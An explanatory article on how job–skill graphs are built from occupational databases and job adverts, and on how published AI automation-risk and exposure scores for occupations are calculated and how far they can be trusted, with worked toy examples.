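# Job–skill graphs and AI risk scores: which occupations they mark for displacement, and how far to trust them

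## What is a job–skill graph, and what does colouring its jobs by risk show?

A job–skill graph is a network that links jobs to the skills they need. Researchers build these graphs from occupational databases or job postings, and use them to see which jobs are similar and how much of a worker's skill would carry over to another job. Some researchers also score each job by how much of its work AI could do, and colour the jobs by that score. *Graph-Based Analysis of AI-Driven Labor Market Transitions* (Dawoud, Samir and colleagues, 2025) maps jobs in Egypt this way, using 9,978 job postings, with high-risk jobs in red, medium-risk jobs in orange and low-risk jobs in green.

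A job–skill graph is a graph in the mathematical sense, a set of points (nodes) joined by lines (edges). Each node is a job or a skill, and each job is joined by an edge to every skill it needs. No edge joins two jobs or two skills.

What counts as a job varies between graphs. The International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for work, defines a job as the set of tasks and duties that one person performs, and an occupation as a set of jobs whose main tasks are highly similar (*Resolution Concerning Updating the International Standard Classification of Occupations*, 2007). A job node in the Egyptian graph is a single advert, while one in a graph built from an occupational database is a whole occupation. In the second kind of graph, a score for "bookkeeper" covers both people who mostly key in invoices and people who mostly deal with the tax office.

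"Skill" is used even more loosely. In *Skill-driven Recommendations for Job Transition Pathways*, Dawson, Williams and Rizoiu (2021) used more than 11,000 skills from Australian job adverts, and the term covered knowledge, abilities, tools and technologies as well as skills in the ordinary sense. Dawoud and colleagues treat activities and tools as separate kinds of node. A graph with several labelled kinds of node and relation is called a knowledge graph. It can record, for example, that a job involves an activity and that the activity requires a tool.

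### The databases and classifications behind the maps

Four reference works appear often in this field. Two describe what people in each occupation do and know, and the other two classify occupations.

O*NET is the US Department of Labor's database of the tasks, skills, abilities and work activities of each occupation. It lists 1,016 occupational titles and has data on 923 of them. As of the August 2026 release, 912 have data from job holders and occupational experts, according to O*NET's *What's New?* page. The skills data are ratings. In an example from the data dictionary (O*NET, 2026), eight analysts' importance ratings for farm equipment mechanics average 3.00 for reading comprehension and 2.00 for negotiation. Because an occupation gets a rating even for skills it hardly uses, anyone building a graph with yes-or-no edges must decide how high a rating has to be before a skill counts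 as needed.

ESCO, the European counterpart, is a multilingual classification of occupations and skills. The European Commission, which runs it, says it covers 3,039 occupations and 13,939 skills in 28 languages. The Commission's *Implementation of ESCO* describes separate modules for the concepts and "linking modules" that tie occupations to skills, so ESCO is already close to being a job–skill graph. Editors choose these links and change them. *ESCO v1.2.1* (2025) revised the links of occupations that had collected too many skills, without adding or removing any content. Graphs built from successive editions can therefore have the same nodes but different edges.

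US federal agencies classify workers by occupation using the Standard Occupational Classification (SOC). It has 867 detailed occupations, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Standard Occupational Classification* page. The current version dates from 2018, and agencies are due to start switching to a new one in 2028, according to the timetable in the Bureau's *2028 SOC Revision*. The international equivalent is the ILO's International Standard Classification of Occupations (ISCO), which groups jobs by the level and kind of skill they require. Each extra digit in an ISCO code narrows the group. For example, 4 stands for clerical support workers, 43 for numerical and material recording clerks, and 431 for numerical clerks.

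Map makers need these codes because official employment statistics use them. To join skills from one system to employment figures from another, they use a crosswalk, a table that translates one classification's codes into the other's. O*NET publishes a crosswalk between its own codes and the 2018 SOC.

### A graph of four jobs

The toy example below uses invented skill lists and scores. Its colours follow the cut-offs that Dawoud and colleagues use: red for scores of 60 or more, orange for 30 to just under 60, and green for below 30.

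| Job | Skills it needs | Score (invented) | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-entry clerk | typing, record checking, spreadsheets | 80 | red |
| Bookkeeper | record checking, spreadsheets, ledgers, tax rules | 65 | red |
| Office manager | record checking, spreadsheets, budgeting, staff scheduling | 30 | orange |
| Electrician | wiring, fault finding, safety rules | 15 | green |

This graph has four job nodes, ten skill nodes and 14 edges. Record checking and spreadsheets each connect to three jobs, and the other eight skills connect to one job each.

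Removing the skill nodes and linking any two jobs that share a skill produces a job–job network. In this example, the clerk, the bookkeeper and the office manager form a triangle, and the electrician has no links. All three sides of the triangle are based on the same two skills.

A bare count of shared skills favours jobs with long lists, since a job that needs forty things will overlap a little with almost anything. The usual correction is the Jaccard similarity, which divides the skills two jobs share by all the skills that either of them needs:

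J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The clerk and the office manager share two skills and need five between them: typing, record checking, spreadsheets, budgeting and staff scheduling. Their Jaccard similarity is therefore 2/5, or 0.4. The clerk and the bookkeeper also have a similarity of 2/5. The bookkeeper and the office manager share the same two skills but need six between them, so their similarity is 2/6, or about 0.33. The electrician has a similarity of zero with each of the others.

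Jaccard similarity is the same in both directions, and a career move has a direction. The skill transfer rate takes that into account by dividing the shared skills by the skills of the job the worker leaves:

T(A → B) = |A ∩ B| / |A|

For a clerk who becomes an office manager the rate is 2/3. Record checking and spreadsheets carry over, and only typing stays behind.

The transfer rate of 2/3 is the share of the clerk's old skills that remain useful in the office manager's job. The share of the new job's skills that the clerk already has is only 2/4, because the manager's job needs four skills and the clerk has two of them. The two missing skills, budgeting and staff scheduling, are most of what makes it a manager's job.

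The problem is clearer in the reverse move. An office manager who becomes a data-entry clerk has a transfer rate of only 2/4, because the clerk's job doesn't use budgeting or scheduling. But the manager already meets 2/3 of the clerk's requirements and needs to learn only typing. Ranking the two moves by transfer rate would make the promotion look easier than the step down.

Unlike Jaccard, Dawson and colleagues' similarity measure gives more weight to the skills that matter most in each job. But it still gives a pair of jobs the same score in both directions, and they note that real moves are easier one way than the other. So they added facts about both jobs, including the years of education and experience each requires and what it pays. They then trained a model on 2,999 job changes from an Australian household survey and an equal number of random pairings, and it told the two apart with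 76% accuracy.

The toy example also makes the clerk's move look easier than it is. Dawoud and colleagues give a real example of the same move, from data-entry clerk (risk score 78.5%) to administrative manager (29%). The two jobs share five skills, including document management and data verification, but the manager's job needs 40. A clerk would have to acquire the other 35, among them team leadership, budget management and strategic planning, and the Jaccard similarity between the jobs is 12%. The move still passes their test of a realistic transition, which requires that the jobs share at least three skills and that the worker keep at least half of the old ones. The test sets no minimum for the share of the new job's skills that the worker already has, which here is an eighth.

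### Exposure, automation risk and displacement

The scores need as much care as the edges, because writers on this subject often use three different ideas as if they were one.

Exposure is the extent to which AI could do or speed up an occupation's tasks. It does not by itself imply job loss. A translator whose drafts now take half the time is exposed, whether commissions fall or double. Displacement is the loss of jobs or hours because a technology takes over work that people did. An automation risk score is a number meant to express either how likely a machine is to take over a job's work or how much of that work it could take over. A clerk's score of 80 could mean that the job has an 80% chance of disappearing or that AI could do 80% of its tasks, and people who publish such scores do not always make clear which they mean.

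For the Egyptian map, Dawoud and colleagues define their risk score as "a probability of displacement", but they calculate it by breaking each advert into tasks, having an AI system judge which of them generative AI could automate, and adding up the automatable ones, weighted by importance. A score of 78.5% for a data-entry clerk therefore means that a little over three-quarters of the job, by weight, consists of tasks AI could do. The calculation leaves out wages, the price of software and the employer's plans. It also specifies no time period, and a probability of losing a job means little without knowing whether it covers the next year or the next twenty.

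Several things have to happen before a clerk loses a job to AI. First, the system has to be capable of doing the tasks well enough in that particular workplace, with its smudged forms and inconsistent records, and not only in a test. Then the employer has to adopt it, which depends on cost, the law and whether customers and staff will accept it. The review *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) points out that the usual exposure measures assess whether automation is feasible but ignore the economic, legal, ethical and social factors that determine how likely and how fast adoption is.

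After a firm adopts AI, a clerk may finish the day's records by three o'clock, but the firm still has to reorganise the work before the saved hours add up to a post it can do without. Much of the effect seems to be lost at this step. In the studies that del Rio-Chanona and colleagues collected, AI raised productivity by 20–60% in controlled trials and by 15–30% in field experiments. The gains were generally smaller still where researchers observed firms without running an experiment, which the reviewers read as a sign of trouble fitting the tools into existing work. They also found that traditional companies often change little in how they organise work, even where individual employees get faster.

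Last, employers decide whether to dismiss people, leave vacancies unfilled, or keep everyone and take on more business. Displacement can happen without dismissals. The review cites evidence that American companies that adopted AI hired fewer workers aged 22 to 25.

A score built from tasks is evidence about AI's capability, which is only the first step in this sequence. It therefore supports reading red as "AI could do much of this work", but concluding that "these people will lose their jobs" requires separate evidence. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues are even more cautious and consider it unclear whether exposure is good or bad for workers.

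### Three claims in one picture

A reader of a risk-coloured map will draw three conclusions from it: certain jobs are at risk, certain jobs belong together, and workers in the at-risk jobs could move to certain others. Each conclusion depends on different parts of the map, so one can be sound even if another is not.

The scores alone determine which jobs are marked as at risk. Without any edges, the clerk and the bookkeeper in the toy graph would still be red. The colours also hide differences between scores. The clerk at 80 and the bookkeeper at 65 are the same red, but a one-point drop would turn the office manager from orange at 30 to green. The administrative manager in the Egyptian data is green at 29.0%, one point below the cutoff for orange.

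The edges alone determine which jobs belong together, so cutting the clerk's score from 80 to 20 would not change the triangle of office jobs. Small differences in wording can break the triangle, though. If the clerk's advert asked for "Excel" and the manager's for "spreadsheets", and these were counted as separate skills, the two jobs would share one skill out of six and their similarity would fall from 0.4 to 0.17. Dawoud and colleagues merge such variants before they draw any edges. Jobs that belong together can still differ in risk, as in the office triangle, where two corners are red and one is orange.

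The claim about where workers could go depends on both the edges and the scores, so errors in either can make it wrong. On the toy map, the clerk has two routes with the same Jaccard similarity and transfer rate. Moving to bookkeeper lowers the risk score by 15 points but leads to another red job, while moving to office manager lowers it by 50. No route leads to electrician, the safest of the four jobs, although many people have retrained as electricians from scratch. The map also leaves out vacancies. In an office with six clerks and one manager, the only manager's post is already filled.

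## How is the graph built from occupational databases and job adverts?

The edges of a job–skill graph come from occupational databases, job adverts or both, and the source determines what an edge means. An edge between "bookkeeper" and "spreadsheets" could mean that trained analysts thought spreadsheets important for bookkeepers, that the editor of a classification listed them for that occupation, or that employers asked for them in adverts.

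### What O*NET holds

O*NET describes each occupation in several separate files. Its list of skills has 35 entries, such as writing, negotiation and equipment maintenance. In May 2026 O*NET split the list into *Essential Skills*, ten skills that people need for most jobs, and *Transferable Skills*, 25 that they can use across different jobs. O*NET rates each skill on two scales for each of 910 occupations. Importance runs from 1 (not important) to 5 (extremely important), and level measures how advanced the skill has to be. For example, speaking may be equally important to a receptionist and a barrister, but the barrister needs it at a higher level. O*NET also rates 52 abilities, such as oral comprehension, on the same two scales.

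Tasks are far more specific. O*NET's *Task Statements* lists 18,838 of them. A task counts as "core" if it has a relevance of at least 67% and an average importance of at least 3. Each task belongs to exactly one occupation, so tasks alone can't link occupations. O*NET links them through detailed work activities, which are more general descriptions that each cover several tasks. O*NET's *GWAs to IWAs to DWAs* lists 2,087 of these activities, and two occupations can be linked if their tasks fall under the same one.

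O*NET is only partly a survey of workers. Workers and occupational experts rate the tasks, knowledge and work activities, according to O*NET's *Appendix 2. Item Rating Level Statistics*. Eight trained analysts per occupation rate the skills, using information from O*NET. Workers tend to disagree with each other more than the analysts do, at least in the samples in O*NET's *Data Dictionary* (2026). When 28 clinical laboratory technologists rated how important knowledge of law and government was to their job, the average was 2.52, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.93 to 3.11.

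O*NET updates its skill ratings much more slowly than its overall update count suggests. Its *Occupation Update Summary* reports that an average of 848 out of 923 occupations were updated per year from 2016 to 2025, but that count covers many kinds of data. The August 2026 release renewed skill ratings for 157 occupations, release 30.0 for 78 and release 29.0 for 101. At that average pace, renewing the ratings for all 910 occupations would take about eight releases. *NLP Occupational Emergence Analysis* (Nordfors, 2026) describes O*NET's skill updates as a five-year cycle, which looks optimistic given these counts.

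### What ESCO holds

ESCO is much more detailed, with nearly 400 times as many skills as O*NET. Its editors label each link between an occupation and a skill as essential or optional. People in the occupation usually need the essential skills whoever employs them, and may need the optional ones depending on the employer, the country or the setting. ESCO doesn't rate importance, so an essential skill that takes up most of the day gets the same kind of edge as one that takes five minutes.

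A graph builder still has to decide whether to count optional links. Suppose typing and record checking are essential for a data-entry clerk, and record checking, ledgers and tax rules are essential for a bookkeeper. Spreadsheets are optional for both. If only essential links count, the two jobs share one skill out of four, a Jaccard similarity of 0.25. Including optional links raises the similarity to 0.4, because the jobs then share two skills out of five.

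ESCO and O*NET can look more stable than the work they describe. Chen, Sun and Yuan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Skills*, compared the 2018 and 2022 editions and found that 96% of ESCO's occupations and 86% of O*NET's had stayed the same. But tasks had changed in 46% of the O*NET occupations that they could match one to one. The work itself may have changed in more of these occupations, since O*NET may not have revisited some of the others in those four years.

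### How ratings become edges

O*NET has 31,850 importance ratings, one for each pairing of 910 occupations with 35 skills. If every rating became an edge, all jobs would look identical, so a rule has to remove most of the ratings.

The obvious rule is a flat cut-off, such as drawing an edge wherever importance is at least 3, but many ratings are close to that value. In O*NET, sales managers average 2.91 across the 35 skills. The farm equipment mechanics in the data dictionary's example score 3.00 for reading comprehension and 2.88 for writing. The standard errors show that all eight analysts gave reading a 3, while seven gave writing a 3 and one gave it a 2. A cut-off at 3 would therefore exclude writing from the mechanics' skills because of one analyst's rating.

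A flat cut-off has a second problem, which is that skills like reading and speaking pass it in a great many jobs and so link nearly everything to nearly everything. Alabdulkareem, Frank and colleagues (2018), in *Unpacking the Polarization of Workplace Skills*, used a relative rule instead before they looked for clusters of skills. They borrowed it from trade economics, where revealed comparative advantage (RCA) compares a product's share of a country's exports with its share of world exports. For jobs, the formula compares a skill's share of one job's ratings with its share of all jobs' ratings:

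RCA(j, s) = [r(j, s) / R(j)] / [R(s) / R]

Here r(j, s) is the importance of skill s in job j, R(j) is the sum of the ratings for job j, R(s) is the sum of the ratings for skill s across all jobs, and R is the sum of every rating in the table. The job gets an edge to the skill if the result is above 1, meaning that the job relies on the skill more than jobs in general do.

The following example uses invented ratings for three jobs, with the RCA in brackets.

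| Job | Reading | Negotiation | Repairing | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-entry clerk | 3 (1.15) | 2 (1.10) | 1 (0.64) | 6 |
| Office manager | 4 (1.02) | 4 (1.46) | 1 (0.43) | 9 |
| Electrician | 3 (0.86) | 1 (0.41) | 4 (1.92) | 8 |
| Sum | 10 | 7 | 6 | 23 |

Reading makes up 3/6 of the clerk's ratings and 10/23 of all ratings, so its RCA for the clerk is 0.5/0.435, or 1.15, and the clerk gets an edge to reading. The electrician also rates 3 for reading but gets no edge, because reading is a smaller share of the electrician's total. The clerk gets an edge to negotiation with a rating of only 2.

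The two rules produce different maps. With a flat cut at 3, all three jobs require reading as a skill, and the clerk is as similar to the electrician as to the office manager (0.5 in both cases). With RCA, the clerk and the manager have identical skills, and the electrician shares none with either.

The second map is closer to common sense, but it ignores the overall level of a job's ratings. RCA depends only on proportions, so a job rated 4 on every skill would get the same edges as a job rated 2 on every skill. The map therefore wouldn't show a worker how hard it would be to move from the second job to the first. The edges also depend on where the scale starts. If we subtract 1 from every rating, so that "not important" counts as zero, the manager's RCA for reading drops from 1.02 to exactly 1 and the edge disappears.

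Even after a builder has settled which jobs need which skills, linking jobs that share skills can produce a tangle. Aufiero, De Marzo and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping job fitness and skill coherence into wages*, used 68 O*NET skills and areas of knowledge, and their unfiltered job–job network was almost fully connected. Their measure of similarity gives less credit for common skills:

B(j, j′) = [sum of 1/u(s) over the shared skills] / max(d(j), d(j′))

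Here u(s) is the number of jobs that need skill s, and d(j) is the number of skills that job j needs. In the four-job graph of the previous section, three jobs need record checking and three need spreadsheets, so each counts as a third of a shared skill. The clerk and the bookkeeper score (1/3 + 1/3)/4, or about 0.17. A skill that only those two jobs needed would have counted as a half. Aufiero and colleagues then compared each link with what would be expected in a random network whose jobs and skills had similar numbers of edges, and kept only the links that chance couldn't easily explain.

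### How adverts become edges

Adverts are free text, so software has to identify the skills in them before it can add edges to the graph. The simplest method searches for words from a list, so it finds more skills in adverts that name them explicitly. Chen and colleagues point out that it would find three skills in a request for Python and R for data analysis, but only one in a request for "relevant software for data analysis", though the second job probably needs at least as many. It also misses implied skills. For example, a job that involves publishing in international journals needs good English and academic writing, even if the advert mentions neither.

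Chen and colleagues built a more elaborate system for 14 million adverts that Chinese listed firms posted between 2018 and 2022. It first assigns each advert to the O*NET occupation with the most similar title. It then splits the advert's text into sentences and discards those about degrees, pay or the company. It compares each remaining sentence with every ESCO skill and selects up to five that are close enough in meaning.

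Closeness in meaning becomes a number through embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a language model produces for a piece of text, and we can picture it as an arrow. Texts with related meanings get arrows that point in similar directions. The cosine similarity measures the angle between two arrows a and b:

sim(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The similarity between two embeddings is 1 when their arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but two are enough to show the calculation. If "Excel" is (0.8, 0.6) and "spreadsheets" is (0.6, 0.8), both arrows have length 1 and the similarity is 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96. If "welding" is (0.6, −0.8), its similarity to "Excel" is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0. Chen and colleagues accept a match at 0.6 or above.

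The researchers had no large collection of advert sentences labelled by people with ESCO skills, so they had a language model, DeepSeek-V3.1, write realistic advert sentences for each skill. They then trained their system to place matching sentences and skills close together and mismatched ones far apart. This training lets the system recognise skills that employers imply, but it relied partly on imitations of adverts.

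Matching everything to a fixed list resolves many synonyms, because "Excel" and "spreadsheets" can both map to the same ESCO skill. Without such a list, a builder can compare the phrases from the adverts with each other and merge any pair whose similarity is above a chosen threshold. Choosing the threshold takes judgement, because one that is too high keeps "bookkeeping" and "keeping accounts" apart, while one that is too low may merge "Java" and "JavaScript", which are different programming languages. Merging in chains is also risky, because if A is close to B and B is close to C, merging both pairs puts A and C together even if they have little in common.

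Adverts also provide a natural weight for each edge. If 70 out of 100 adverts for bookkeepers name spreadsheets and five name French, the weights are 0.7 and 0.05, and the builder can apply a cut-off or the RCA formula to them. Skills can be counted in more than one way. Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, uses both the share of adverts that name at least one skill from a category and the category's share of all the skills named. A nursing advert that lists six caregiving skills adds one to the first count and six to the second. In US adverts from the last quarter of 2025, business operations skills came first by a wide margin on the first count, appearing in more than 70% of adverts. On the second count, they led in only 20 states, while healthcare and caregiving skills led in 25.

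### Linking O*NET's tasks to ESCO's skills

Some builders want O*NET's occupations together with ESCO's detailed skills. To combine the two, Chen and colleagues applied the same idea of text similarity to O*NET's task descriptions. They linked each task t to every ESCO skill s with a similarity of at least 0.6, and then gave each occupation o all the skills linked to any of its tasks:

S(t) = {s : sim(t, s) ≥ 0.6}

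B(o) = the union of S(t) over all tasks t of occupation o

They explain this indirect method by saying that O*NET "does not directly enumerate skills". O*NET does in fact rate 35 skills, but that is far too few to compare with the detailed requests in adverts.

Because the method takes the union of matches across an occupation's tasks, a skill needs to match only one task to be included. A skill that a bookkeeper uses once a year therefore counts as much as one used every hour. Occupations with long task lists also tend to collect more skills. Chen and colleagues report that their findings hold with cut-offs of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.8. This supports using the map to compare firms on average, as they do, but it doesn't show that any particular link is correct, which matters to someone using the map to plan a career move.

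The linked list served as a baseline for checking whether employers were asking for skills that the databases didn't yet associate with an occupation. Some firms were already asking for skills missing from an occupation's 2018 baseline before those skills appeared in the 2022 one. Adverts can therefore be ahead of the databases, and firms with more AI patents asked for such skills more often. These firms also listed more skills in general, so the number of edges a job gets from adverts depends partly on who is hiring.

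### What an edge means, and what is missing

| Source | Who makes the link | What an edge means | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| O*NET skills | Trained analysts | The skill matters in this occupation, in their judgement | Specialised skills; differences between employers |
| O*NET tasks | Workers and occupational experts | People in this occupation do this | Recent changes in the work |
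| ESCO | Editors | The occupation usually or sometimes needs the skill | How much the skill matters; recent changes |
| Job adverts | Employers, by way of extraction software | An employer asked for the skill | Skills taken for granted; jobs nobody advertises |

What employers ask for in adverts is especially unreliable evidence about a job, because it can change while the job stays the same. Chen and colleagues cite Modestino and colleagues (2016), who found that US firms raised their education and experience requirements during the Great Recession, when there were plenty of applicants. They also cite Wiles and Horton (2025), who found that firms given AI-written drafts posted more jobs but with less informative descriptions. If more employers start using such drafts, graphs built from adverts could get worse even as the number of adverts grows.

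Employers also leave out skills they take for granted. Few adverts for bus drivers mention staying calm when a passenger shouts. O*NET does better here because its analysts must rate all 35 skills for every occupation, including those no employer would think to mention. Neither source captures tacit skill well. This is know-how that people struggle to describe, such as a mechanic's sense that an engine sounds wrong.

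Many jobs never appear on job sites. Employers often fill posts by promotion or word of mouth, and informal work, which has no contract or registration, is rarely advertised in writing. The three Chinese sites that Chen and colleagues used mainly serve white-collar and professional workers. That suits a study of listed firms, but a map of a whole economy built from the same sites would include too many accountants and too few street vendors. Occupational databases include manual jobs whether or not anyone is advertising them, although a standard profile of a tailor may not describe one who works informally at home.

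New occupations are difficult for any method that relies on a fixed list. Chen and colleagues' system assigns every advert to an O*NET occupation, however low the similarity, so an advert for an entirely new kind of job ends up under the closest old title. Nordfors, who works for the CV-platform company BOLD, avoids occupational lists and looks for groups of people who use the same vocabulary in their CVs. In 8.2 million US CVs, a shared vocabulary for AI work formed quickly in early 2024, but people in existing careers picked it up and no distinct group of workers formed around it. If that is right, out-of-date skills on existing nodes are a bigger problem than the lack of an "AI practitioner" node. Nordfors argues that CVs show what people do, whereas adverts show what employers request. This is a fair point, but people write CVs to get hired, which gives them a reason to exaggerate.

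### Broad and narrow labels

The breadth of the skill labels can change the graph as much as the choice of source can. Broad labels make different jobs look similar. In the four-job graph, the clerk and the electrician share no skills. Replacing "record checking" and "fault finding" with a single label, "finding errors", gives them one shared skill out of five and raises their similarity from 0 to 0.2, although neither can do any more of the other's work than before.

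Indeed Hiring Lab sorts more than 3,000 skills into 47 broad categories. Project managers, data analysts and retail workers all need skills in the "business operations" category, which appears in 97.7% of project management adverts and 96.1% of customer service adverts. It covers both managing an office calendar and serving customers by phone, which Indeed separates at the next level down. A graph that used only the 47 categories would link project management and customer service jobs because they share this label.

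Broad job labels cause a similar problem. When Aufiero and colleagues sorted occupations into 95 groups, some were so wide that unrelated skills seemed to belong together. For example, medicine and dentistry seemed related to law and government. They switched to 873 detailed occupations to work out which skills were related.

Narrow labels have the opposite effect and make similar jobs look different. In the extreme case, a graph that used O*NET's tasks as its skill nodes would have no shared skills, so two nearly identical clerical jobs would be as far apart as a clerk and a surgeon. Using detailed work activities instead restores some of the links. Narrow labels can also hide larger patterns. *Inferring Networks of Interdependent Labor Skills to Illuminate Urban Economic Structure* compared two networks that linked skills by how often they occurred together in US metropolitan areas. The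 network built from O*NET's broader elements had two clear lobes, while the one built from its more specific work activities showed little overall structure. The two sets of labels also differ in kind, so breadth may not fully explain the difference.

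## How does each job get its risk score?

Researchers who build a job–skill graph can score each job's risk themselves, as Dawoud and colleagues did for Egypt, or use scores that others have published. Nearly all the published scores use O*NET's descriptions of occupations, but they compare those descriptions with different things, such as experts' opinions about machines, a list of AI applications, a rule about time saved, or records of what people ask chatbots to do.

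### Frey and Osborne's probabilities

*The future of employment* (Frey and Osborne, 2017; first circulated in 2013) is the source of the best-known automation risk score, which is now mainly of historical interest. Frey and Osborne estimated a "probability of computerisation" for 702 US occupations. They began with three things that machines did badly: perceiving and handling objects in messy surroundings, creative work, and tasks that depend on social intelligence. They called these "engineering bottlenecks" and expected jobs that involve a lot of them to resist automation.

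Together with a group of machine-learning researchers, they then labelled 70 occupations by hand, choosing only the ones they felt most sure about. They read O*NET's task descriptions and asked whether state-of-the-art computer-controlled equipment could do the job, given enough data. An occupation got a 1 if they thought machines could do all of its tasks, and a 0 otherwise.

To extend the labels to the other 632 occupations, they described every occupation with nine O*NET variables:

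- for perception and handling: finger dexterity, manual dexterity and how often the job involves cramped spaces
- for creativity: originality and knowledge of fine arts
- for social intelligence: social perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion, and assisting and caring for others.

"The Future of Employment" used O*NET's level ratings for every job trait except work in cramped spaces. On the manual dexterity scale, screwing in a light bulb rates low and open-heart surgery rates high.

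They then trained a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples how to label new ones. It gives each occupation a number f, which is higher the more the occupation's nine variables resemble those of the occupations labelled 1. A standard formula turns f into a probability:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−f))

An f of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, and an f of 2 gives 0.88.

Frey and Osborne tested the classifier by training it on half of the labelled occupations and having it predict the labels of the other half. They repeated this a hundred times with different halves. Given one occupation labelled 1 and another labelled 0, the classifier ranked the pair correctly about 89% of the time. This shows that the labels were consistent with the nine variables, but not that they were right, because the test compared predictions with the researchers' own opinions. As they acknowledge, nobody can know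 whether an occupation is truly automatable until someone has automated it.

Frey and Osborne called a probability above 0.7 high risk and one below 0.3 low risk. The high-risk occupations accounted for 47% of US employment in 2010, the medium-risk ones for 19% and the low-risk ones for 33%. They did not try to estimate how many jobs machines would take, although the 47% became famous as a forecast of job losses. They wrote that machines could take over the high-risk occupations within "some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two".

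The bottlenecks have since changed. *Rethinking Automation Risk* (Broady, Dunson and Barr, 2026) describes robots that combine vision with touch to handle objects in cluttered spaces. It also cites an experiment in which people rated jokes by ChatGPT 3.5 as at least as funny as jokes by humans. A map that uses the 2013 probabilities still gives a job a lower risk score for needing originality, because those probabilities assume that machines have little of it.

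### From 47% to 9%

Frey and Osborne gave everyone in an occupation the same probability of automation. In *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016) objected that people with the same job title often do different work. Frey and Osborne gave bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks a 98% probability, but in US survey data, only 24% of these clerks could do their jobs with neither group work nor face-to-face contact. Retail salespeople had a 92% probability, and only 4% could do their jobs with neither.

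Arntz and colleagues therefore gave each worker a separate score. They used PIAAC, an international survey that tests adults' skills and asks what they do at work. Its occupational codes are broad, so each American in the survey matched several of Frey and Osborne's probabilities. The researchers estimated how the probabilities varied with workers' tasks and other characteristics. They gave more weight to whichever of a worker's possible probabilities was closest to the estimate, and repeated both steps until the weights stopped changing. The resulting equation predicted each worker's score from that worker's own answers.

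Only 9% of US workers scored 70% or more. The share also averaged 9% across 21 countries, ranging from 6% in Korea and Estonia to 12% in Germany and Austria.

A fall that large is possible because both studies count only workers who score above a cut-off. Suppose an occupation has 100 workers and a score of 0.75. If everyone gets the occupation's score, all 100 count as high risk. If 40 of them score 0.9 and the other 60 score 0.65, the average is still 0.75, but only 40 count as high risk.

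The equation behind the 9% was trained on Frey and Osborne's probabilities, so the 9% depends on the same 70 labels as the 47% and isn't an independent check on it. If the researchers at Oxford misjudged what machines could do, both figures are wrong. Part of the drop from 47% to 9% may also come from the method, since an equation of this kind usually predicts values that vary less than the ones it was fitted to, which leaves fewer workers at the extremes. The equation includes education, income and firm size as well as tasks, so two people who do identical work can get different scores.

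### AI applications matched to abilities

*Occupational, Industry, and Geographic Exposure to Artificial Intelligence* (Felten, Raj and Seamans, 2021) measures exposure instead of estimating a probability. Its score shows how closely the abilities an occupation needs are related to common uses of AI.

They chose ten AI applications, including image recognition, translation, speech recognition and strategy games. Respondents in an online survey judged how closely each application was related to each of O*NET's 52 abilities. Adding up the ten judgements for an ability gives that ability's exposure:

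A(j) = x(1, j) + x(2, j) + … + x(10, j)

Here x(i, j) is how closely application i is related to ability j. An occupation's score is the average exposure of its abilities, with more weight on the abilities that matter most in it:

AIOE(k) = [sum over j of A(j) × L(j, k) × I(j, k)] / [sum over j of L(j, k) × I(j, k)]

L(j, k) is the prevalence of ability j in occupation k, and I(j, k) is its importance.

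Felten and colleagues illustrate the score by comparing surgeons with meat slaughterers. Both need steady, skilful hands, but surgeons also need a lot of reasoning. Suppose deductive reasoning has an exposure of 6 and manual dexterity an exposure of 2 (both numbers are invented). If both abilities have a weight of 1 for the surgeon, the score is (6 + 2)/2, or 4. If reasoning has a weight of only 0.25 for the slaughterer and dexterity still has a weight of 1, the score is (1.5 + 2)/1.25, or 2.8.

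Because the score is a weighted average, an ability that AI lacks only lowers it, even though in surgery that lack can rule out automation altogether. The surgeon's higher score therefore doesn't mean that AI is closer to performing surgery than to slaughtering animals. The averaging also produces some odd gaps between desk jobs. Accountants are in the 99th percentile and mathematical technicians in the 68th, although both jobs need similar levels of cognitive ability. Felten and colleagues attribute the difference to the other abilities the jobs need, which are mostly sensory for accountants, such as vision and hearing, and more often physical for technicians.

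*How will Language Modelers like ChatGPT Affect Occupations and Industries?* (Felten, Raj and Seamans, 2023) adapted the score to language models by giving language modelling a weight of 1 and the other nine applications a weight of 0. The new scores had a correlation of 0.979 with the old ones. Removing nine of the ten applications made so little difference that the score probably depends much more on how cognitive or physical a job is than on what any particular AI system can do.

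Abilities and skills overlap, so if a job–skill graph's edges also come from O*NET, linked jobs will tend to have similar scores by construction.

### Would AI halve the time a task takes?

Many later studies use the scores that Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, built from individual tasks. They asked whether access to a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, could cut the time a task takes by at least half without lowering the quality. Their rubric has three main classes:

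- **E0, no exposure:** the LLM doesn't save that much time, or it makes the result worse. Repairing faulty products is an example.
- **E1, direct exposure:** the LLM alone can halve the time. This includes translating text and summarising medium-length documents.
- **E2, exposure with added software:** the LLM alone isn't enough, but someone could build software on top of it that would halve the time. Negotiating contracts is in this class, because a system could take in each side's position and suggest a settlement, but many people would have to agree to use it.

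The raters had to assume a model that could handle about 2,000 words at a time and had no access to recent facts unless the user supplied them. They gave a separate label to tasks that needed image capabilities, and the researchers then counted those tasks as E2.

To turn the labels into an occupation's score, Eloundou and colleagues used three different weights for E2. The lowest score counts only E1 tasks, the highest counts E1 and E2 equally, and the middle one, which they used for most of their analysis, counts each E2 task as half:

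score = share of E1 tasks + w × share of E2 tasks, where w is 0, 0.5 or 1

The choice of weight can change a job's colour. For example, suppose a clerk has ten equally weighted tasks, of which four are E1, three are E2 and three are E0. The map colours jobs red if they score 0.5 or higher and green if they score lower.

| Weight for added software | Calculation | Score | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|
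| 0 | 4/10 | 0.40 | green |
| 0.5 | (4 + 1.5)/10 | 0.55 | red |
| 1 | (4 + 3)/10 | 0.70 | red |

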